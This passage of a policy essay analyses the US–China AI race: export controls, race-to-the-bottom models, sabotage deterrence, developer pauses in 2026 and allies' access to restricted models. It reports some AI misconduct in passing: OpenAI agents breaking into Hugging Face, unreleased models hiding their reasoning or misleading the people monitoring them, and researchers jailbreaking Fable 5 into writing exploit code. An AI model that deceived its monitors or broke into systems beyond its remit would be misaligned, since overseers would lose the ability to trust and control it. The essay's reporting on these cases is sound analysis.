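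The OVERWATCH bill would let committees of Congress review and block such sales, much as they can for weapons. The MATCH bill would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines. Both were pending when Amodei endorsed them in June. On 2 December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing controls strictly, and called a middle course more likely.

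Smugglers get chips into China that the US government does not allow companies to sell there. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Chinese companies can use banned chips without smuggling them by renting access to them in other countries. This remote access could give China the use of a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures relayed by the Russian site ServerNews. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's entire output for the year. The projection predates the Commerce Department's November restrictions on overseas data centres, which should reduce it if officials can identify the real customers.

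Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is cheap because it avoids repeating the trial and error that went into the stronger model. It is also hard to stop because the fraudulent accounts used to collect the outputs can look like those of ordinary customers. Anthropic points out that distillation still takes a fair amount of compute, so chip controls limit it too.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results, weaker in hacking than in making web pages, fit the accusation. American developers block many requests to write cyberattacks, so a company copying their models would collect few good examples of hacking but plenty of good web pages. This evidence is only suggestive, because Moonshot may have spent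 less effort on hacking. Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking, because a company can't copy a model until someone else has built it.

Published research lets a follower skip experiments that others have paid for. This helps both sides, since Chinese companies publish many details of their models and American engineers can read them.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

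Critics argue that export controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experienced customers. If this is right, controls give the United States an advantage for a few years but leave it with a rival it can no longer influence.

Huawei's output of AI chips will nearly double in 2026. To make up for weak chips, it joins hundreds of them into one system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* reports that buyers in China are increasingly required to choose Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s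 AI Hardware Claims* examines.

Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls of 2022, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Chinese companies have also struggled to switch to domestic chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still answered most of its users' questions on Western hardware at the time. Huawei's success in 2025 depended partly on foreign parts, since its leading chip contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026.

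The export controls help Huawei by bringing it customers but hurt it by denying its suppliers the best chipmaking machines. At present the lack of machines matters more. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, because China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines before then.

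The weak demand for H200s counts against loosening the controls. If American restrictions were the main reason China was turning to its own chips, permission to buy should have produced a rush of orders. Either Beijing wanted self-sufficiency regardless, or the controls have already convinced it that American supplies are unsafe. In both cases, selling more chips now would do little to slow Huawei. But critics of the controls could still be right about the 2030s, and a policy designed around 2028 may look worse by then.

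### How the lead could grow

A bigger supply of chips lets American developers train larger models and run more experiments. Anthropic argues that these experiments produce better training methods, which make each chip more useful, and that the effect will strengthen as models do more of the research. The country with the best models would then improve them fastest. Rhodium Group considers this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, central to the debate over American controls.

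Faster progress would also make a seven-month lead a larger gap in what the models can do. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. If AI doubled the speed of research on both sides, the same lead would be about 16 points.

The gains may spread to Chinese developers, however. Anthropic says these developers already use American models to speed up their own research, and any company can use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 in the same way. American developers could prevent some of this by keeping their strongest models to themselves. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, but American customers and allies would also have to wait for those models.

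### A test of the forecast

The most useful measure of the American lead would be the gap in months on private tests, repeated for each leading Chinese model and published with an estimate of the compute used to develop it, including chips rented abroad. CAISI already does the testing. Compute is harder to estimate, but without that estimate nobody can tell whether a Chinese model did well because of better methods or because its developer obtained more chips.

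The November 2026 restrictions allow a fair test of whether compute is decisive. If it is, and officials enforce the rules, the gap should pass 12 months by about the end of 2027, allowing time for Chinese developers to outgrow the chips they already have. If China's access to compute falls further behind but its models stay about six months back, Anthropic's forecast is wrong and the other ways of catching up matter more than the company thinks. The relevant measure of China's self-sufficiency is the gap for the best model trained entirely on Chinese chips and without the outputs of American models. Testers would also need access to unreleased models. CAISI has agreements that give it early access to American ones but has none with Chinese developers.

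## Whether a lead buys safety or speeds the race

Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months partly because it expects a developer well ahead of its rivals to take more care. It argues that when Chinese companies are level or just behind, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks the more careful side should be in front. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

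Opponents reply that a country can only get a lead by racing for it. If the United States builds faster and restricts China's access to chips to gain time for caution later, China hurries too, and that time may never come. A lead could both buy time and speed up the race, in which case it matters which effect is larger.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which two or more teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

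A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can match its score only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the rival on average, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

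s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, for example, the rival would have to drop to a safety level of 0.3 to catch up. Catching up would be worth 0.3 to the rival, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6).

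If enmity stays the same, the model supports Anthropic's claim that a larger lead makes the leader safer. But a coalition that pools its members' chips and denies them to China may increase enmity as well as the lead, if Beijing concludes that losing would leave it permanently at the coalition's mercy. In the last two rows of the table, a coalition has increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%. If enmity rises to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises to 62.5% despite the larger lead. The coalition makes the race safer only when the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

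This calculation uses the rival's enmity, so Beijing's view of the coalition matters more here than the members' view of Beijing. Amodei's 2024 plan to share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition could reduce that enmity if China believed the offer was open to it. His plan to use military superiority as a "stick" would increase it.

The number of teams also matters. If every team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The risk rises because the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, which is usually smaller when there are more teams. For an American company whose closest competitor is also American, a long national lead over China would do little to relieve the pressure to cut safety. Belfield's allied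 partnership would deal with this by absorbing the competing American projects.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody can convert a seven-month lead into a value of Δ, so the model shows whether a factor raises or lowers the danger, but not how dangerous the real race is. It also leaves out spying, copying and agreements, and assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

Some of the simplifications make the race look more dangerous than it is. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but real customers will pay for a reliable product. Other simplifications leave out dangers. A real lead shrinks when a rival copies the leader's work, and people who underestimate the chance of a disaster will take more risk than the formula predicts. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

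The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter is particularly doubtful for AI, because trailing developers also release powerful models. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which both sides affect the risk. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because its own care protects it less.

They also consider races between different kinds of government, assuming that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy that cuts corners than when racing another democracy. This counts against the idea that a democratic lead assures safety, because competing with a careless rival lowers democracies' standards too.

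### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a less gloomy conclusion about information by allowing for luck. In their model, a team whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·d)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team with an advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the team with the higher score always wins and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

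Learning how close a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. Teams compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the one behind has little chance of winning and the one ahead can relax, but they cut corners to get in front when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of the teams' positions makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, this effect reverses when m, the measure of decisiveness, is about 6.

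They illustrate this with missiles and satellites. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they had already lost. The Soviet Union didn't show its missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the country rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Honest figures might have prevented much of that build-up. In the case of the Sputnik satellite, accurate information sped up the race instead. The launch proved publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later.

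The case for publishing careful measurements of the American lead depends on how much a few months' advantage matters. If it rarely decides anything, accurate figures should calm both governments, particularly when rumours exaggerate how close the race is. But if AI soon begins to improve itself, a few months could decide a great deal, and a report that China was only just behind might frighten Washington into taking more risks.

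A large lead may not reduce risk either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A country that badly wants to avoid losing, and can no longer win by careful work, has a reason to gamble. This contradicts the simpler formula, in which a larger lead is always safer. Which result applies depends on whether the country behind gives up.

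### The security dilemma

International relations scholars have long described a similar problem with weapons, called the security dilemma. One state arms itself because it cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions. The neighbour arms too for the same reason, and both end up poorer and no safer. This can produce an arms race even when both governments would have preferred to avoid one.

AI seems especially prone to it because outsiders can't easily tell defensive work from offensive. A data centre that trains a model to find and fix security flaws looks exactly like one that trains a model to exploit them, and it may be the same model. American officials describe their chip controls as protection against a stronger Chinese military. Chinese officials can see the controls as an attempt to keep China weak, and so as a reason to spend more on Chinese chips, which American officials then treat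 as a new threat.

However, the security dilemma explains only the part of the competition that comes from fear. If the Chinese government wants AI for prosperity, prestige or control of its own population, it will keep building AI regardless of what the United States does. China began large chip programmes years before the 2022 export controls, which suggests that some of its effort has motives like these. American restraint would then slow the race less than the dilemma implies.

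### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that fears losing could also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that this would happen if one state made an open bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now works at Meta.

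*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if China saw the United States about to build superintelligence, it would act before the project was finished because its survival would be at stake. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the system, and at the Americans' mercy if they kept control. In the paper's scenario, China could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or bribe someone inside the company. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling system, and finally bomb the data centre.

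Hendrycks and colleagues think a defender could do little to stop such an attack. No one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. Since the United States could attack a Chinese project in the same way, neither side would dare try for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. They believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

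If they are right, a lead is useful only until it frightens a rival into attacking. They argue mainly against a proposal by the USCC, the congressional commission on China, for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They imagine it as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily observe. Belfield's partnership would have allied support, but its single large computing cluster in the United States would be exposed in the same way.

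*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which also considers a world of mutual sabotage, mentions two precedents: the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that such a system would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it. The precedents don't show that two great powers at peace could manage this, because the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it.

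*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but objects that an attack on an AI project could start a war. It also argues that better security, perhaps designed by AI, could make secret sabotage impossible. Governments could then threaten each other only with missiles, which is far more dangerous than secretly sabotaging a training run.

A bid for dominance is also hard to identify. Companies improve AI models gradually, on the same chips they use to serve customers, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreed rules of escalation and inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary ones, and suggest that AI inspectors could eventually check a site without revealing its secrets. But governments that could agree on all this would already have much of the trust that deterrence is supposed to replace. No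 sabotage by a rival state was publicly known in 2026, when American developers were reporting much stronger models. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because successful secret sabotage would look like a training run that went badly.

### Tegmark's objection

In reply to Amodei's proposal for an "entente" of democracies, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that winning is worthless if the winner can't control what it has built. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the competition for artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "suicide race". AGI here means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Both sides lose a suicide race if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark also argues that if the West pursued the entente strategy, China almost certainly would too.

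His case depends on timing, because he thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also thinks companies mostly train models not to say bad things, which may leave bad goals intact. He would let companies build controllable tools for medicine, driving or science, but would hold back AGI until its makers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers must.

In their race model, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team far enough ahead can make its AI completely safe. Tegmark denies that a few months' delay is enough for anyone to reach a high level of safety (s in the model). If nobody knows how to make AI safe yet, a lead gives the winner time to work on the problem but doesn't solve it.

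The usual reply is that China would build the system anyway. If an American project has a 30% chance of disaster and a Chinese one has the same chance or higher, leaving the race to China does not reduce the danger and adds the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over this added risk, since supporters of the entente tend to fear lasting dictatorship more than loss of control. Another wrote that the winning move is "agreement", which is different from refusing to play.

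This reply is an argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that racing is wise. The comparison changes if an American slowdown would lead China to slow down too, or if racing makes both projects more careless. The physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close AI race would tolerate a chance of disaster above 10%.

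Amodei restated his position on 30 November 2026, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that he thinks safe AI is possible, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His disagreement with Tegmark is therefore partly about how well researchers can control their models, a factual question on which the events of 2026 provide some evidence.

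### What developers did with the lead in 2026

American developers held back or delayed several models in 2026, and the government intervened once itself.

| Date | Step | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Release |
| June | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days | Customers' access |
| July | OpenAI pauses training after its agents break into Hugging Face | Training |
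| August | OpenAI delays its Astra model and pauses some other work | Release and some development |
| August | Anthropic says it has no plans to release a stronger "Model 2" | Release |
| November | Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security | Training |

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest cases of a company giving up speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman also saw "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, meaning the models pursued aims their developers had not intended.

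OpenAI's delay of Astra was fairly short. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported it on 10 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra widely and reserve only the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A month later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must improve their models more slowly.

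Keeping a model private is the kind of caution that requires the least sacrifice. The developer loses sales, but its research continues and Chinese companies have less to copy, so the national lead may even grow. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily" for programming and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many experimental versions that it never intended to sell. Keeping such a model private protects the public from misuse, but the developer can still use it to build the next one sooner.

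*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and hard, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believe their company can safely release its strongest models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

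The sources are anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous these models are. But neither company denied the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. This report and the summer's break-ins support Tegmark's side of his factual disagreement with Amodei, at least for now.

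### How much of the lead they spent

Chinese models were four to eight months behind in most tests of released models in 2026. Astra's delay and the Commerce Department's order, the two interruptions whose rough length is public, each lasted about three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said how long they paused training. They seem to have given up some of the lead to be cautious, but probably only weeks of it.

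Anthropic could answer that this is what to expect from a narrow lead, and that companies would take more care if they were 12 to 24 months ahead. That is possible, but visible danger seems to have produced more caution than a comfortable lead did. OpenAI paused work in July and August, even though China's Kimi K3 came out in July and made the American lead look smaller than ever. It paused because its agents had broken into another company and because Astra had done alarmingly well at hacking.

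Much of the pressure to hurry also comes from inside the United States. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to help build the means for a joint slowdown. Amodei was among them, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". An Anthropic researcher named Marks, who resigned in September, also said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

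Those competitors are often American. In February, hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude in the dispute over military use, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares, which gave them another reason to keep releasing products. A longer lead over China would not have changed the competition between them or their plans to sell shares.

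The government has done less than the companies. Its June order kept two models from foreigners, which can protect a lead, but didn't require Anthropic to make them safer. Investors and executives complained that Washington was deciding case by case who could use new models, and asked for clear rules, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Trump has mostly treated the lead as a reason to avoid limits. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump wrote several posts about winning the AI race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump.

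A law covering every American developer would remove some of this pressure, because no company would lose customers to a less careful American rival. Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, proposes a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). With such a limit, the lead over China would start to matter in the way Anthropic describes, as the time American companies could take without being overtaken.

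Whether that is enough time depends on how long it takes to learn to control the models. Amodei suggests in his essay that the right choices could make the risk very small, and he writes little about international agreement. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development. If he is right, even a 24-month lead would be too short, and the United States would need China's cooperation to make the risk that small.

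## Whether allies can rely on the leading state

Other democracies would benefit from a longer American lead only if they could count on a share of what it produced. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did little harm to most foreign customers because the more widely used of the two affected models was available again within three weeks. But allied governments now have to plan their cyberdefences and public services knowing that another order could come at a worse time.

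### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of the two risks a state runs in an alliance in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). One is abandonment, in which its partner changes sides or, more often, fails to help when needed. The other is entrapment, in which the partner drags it into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Lowering one risk tends to raise the other, because a state that proves its loyalty finds it harder to stay out of its partner's quarrels, and keeping its distance gives the partner less reason to help.

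In AI, a supplier abandons an ally when it withdraws a model, delays it or offers only an older version. The Netherlands risks entrapment in America's dispute with China when it matches American export controls, because ASML loses Chinese customers and Beijing could retaliate by restricting minerals. A country can protect itself against a cut-off by also using Chinese open-weight models, but Washington may treat this as disloyalty, as the State Department's draft letter about "duplicative initiatives" suggests.

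Snyder thought abandonment was the smaller danger during the Cold War, because the United States had its own reasons to keep western Europe from falling under Soviet control. That reasoning applies only partly to AI. Americans and their allies run much of the same software, so when a German or Korean company fixes a flaw, the fix often protects American systems too. American developers also want foreign revenue. These interests give Washington reason to let allies use good models, but much less reason to give them the best model as soon as it is available.

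### Power over a network's hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a state can coerce others through commerce. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs because participants prefer to connect where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist money, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

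Closed AI models also have hubs, which are the servers of a few companies subject to American law. The June order used these hubs as a chokepoint. Their use as a panopticon, for surveillance, is more a possibility than a fact. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it has promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. Neither policy gives US officials a foreign ministry's documents, but a cautious ministry would consider both policies before uploading any.

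The comparison with SWIFT probably exaggerates American power over models. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with thousands of other banks, but a hospital can change its AI model without losing patients. Farrell and Newman also warn that governments respond to coercion by building ways around the hub, and with AI they can often do so by downloading a Chinese model. American power over advanced chips is much greater because they have no comparable substitute.

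### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, all American, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

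At first, only a few foreign countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* cites a *Financial Times* list of countries that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so a defender who waited for access would lose much of the head start.

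A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order barring all foreign nationals from both models, and it switched both off for everyone. Techzine reports that at least some Glasswing participants kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not explicitly mention.

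The government feared that users could bypass the safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. 9to5Mac also mentions reports that the White House was worried about Chinese access to Mythos. These concerns were serious because only the safeguards kept Fable's public users from Mythos's hacking skills, and in a government test Mythos had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. An official who hears that such safeguards have failed has some reason to act before checking the details.

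The details turned out to be less alarming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could write the same exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it adds that government testers at CAISI called its safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the order kept from allies almost nothing dangerous that they couldn't already get from China. Barring only foreigners was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could use the same trick to get round the safeguards. Export law may have been the quickest tool available, since Trump's executive order of 2 June gave the government no power to block a release.

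Anthropic objected mainly to the process. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order "arbitrary" and suggested that it was part of the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Nobody has produced direct evidence of that motive, and the treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was not the only reason.

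Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the federal government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. The company said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

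On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. Mythos 5 did not return to foreign partners, even though the legal restriction had gone. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about those partners. An ally therefore needs to watch Washington's informal influence over developers as well as its export rules.

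### How partners responded

The G7 leaders discussed the "trusted partners" scheme at Évian. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* cites diplomatic sources who said several delegations raised wider access with American officials there, mainly with Lutnick at the opening dinner. The White House replied that it had "an open line of communication with our allies". Nine days after the leaders' lunch with AI executives, Lutnick approved his own list of trusted partners, and those on it were American.

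NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July was the next opportunity to discuss access. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued beforehand that AI was changing the threats the alliance faced and that NATO had to adapt. But Stanciuc expected access to be discussed informally and hardly at all in the official proceedings. This is a little surprising, because NATO's members promise to defend one another, and a member that cannot find its own software flaws is a weak point for the rest. Anthropic did include NATO as an organisation among the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing.

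The European Union asked for access but refused to change its laws in exchange. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said in early July that the EU wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", as quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls so that everyone applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

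The Emirates' request sounds more polite than the EU's but is more ambitious. Access could satisfy the EU, while Sharaf was asking for influence over American decisions. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could and to "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this view because it sells an alternative to those suppliers, but governments had reached much the same view independently.

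### What allies can use now

For ordinary purposes, allies can use nearly everything that Americans can. Anthropic sells its Fable models abroad, and tbreak found Fable 5.1 available in the Emirates at its release. Access differs mainly for the models most capable of hacking. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the best-documented case.

| Model | First users | ENISA's access |
|---|---|---|
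| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | None |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing partners, then only approved American organisations | September |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Some American organisations | None by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The public, with the strongest hacking abilities held back | About a week after release |

Washington was only partly to blame for the wait. Anthropic had offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides argued for months about its scope, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Even a close ally with expert testers was apparently not guaranteed the newest version. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, had not received version 5.1 by September either.

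Anthropic forecast that other developers would have models of Mythos 5's class in six to 12 months. ENISA's wait for the model took up between a quarter and a half of that time. This delay mattered more than the 19 days without Fable, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. ENISA is also allowed to use the model only for defence, and neither side has said exactly which configuration the agency has.

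The EU had some leverage over Anthropic. From 2 August the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, and Regnier had warned that it would then ensure its access to Mythos if necessary, as IAPP reported. The Commission hasn't said whether this threat worked. OpenAI's much quicker handover, described in The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that a developer's willingness matters at least as much as the law. European law would also be of limited use against another American order, since Anthropic would have to break one government's rules to obey the other's.

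Access widened somewhat in the autumn. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to, and its announcement doesn't limit applicants by country. Mythos 5.2 is now available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But a private company still does the vetting, and the Commerce Department can still withdraw access. Allies also can't study the government's criteria. The administration reportedly finished its framework for new models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

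### Whom foreign publics trust

Foreign voters were wary of American leadership on AI well before the order. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, and a separate sample of Americans, how much they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that in the median country 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

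The EU's score is somewhat inflated because nine of the 25 countries are members, so their citizens were partly judging their own institutions. The American score is more worrying for anyone planning a US-led standards body, which would start with the trust of fewer than four in ten people in the median country. But the question was about regulation, and some people may distrust American rules while still expecting American companies to keep supplying models. The answers don't show how many hold that view.

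Pew asked about alliances more directly in the same round of surveys. More than half of Canadians named the United States as their country's most important ally, and more than half also named it as the greatest threat. This resembles Snyder's description of an ally that depends on a partner and fears it. Public opinion has not stopped governments from signing Pax Silica, which requires very little of them. Opinion would matter more if a coalition required them to give up Chinese trade or spend heavily on a shared project. All of this polling predates the June 2026 order, so Pew would have to repeat the question to find out how much damage the order did.

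### What would make a promise credible

The United States can promise to keep supplying its allies, but the promise gives them little assurance if the current president or the next one can suddenly cancel it. Governments have several ways to make cancellation slower or more difficult.
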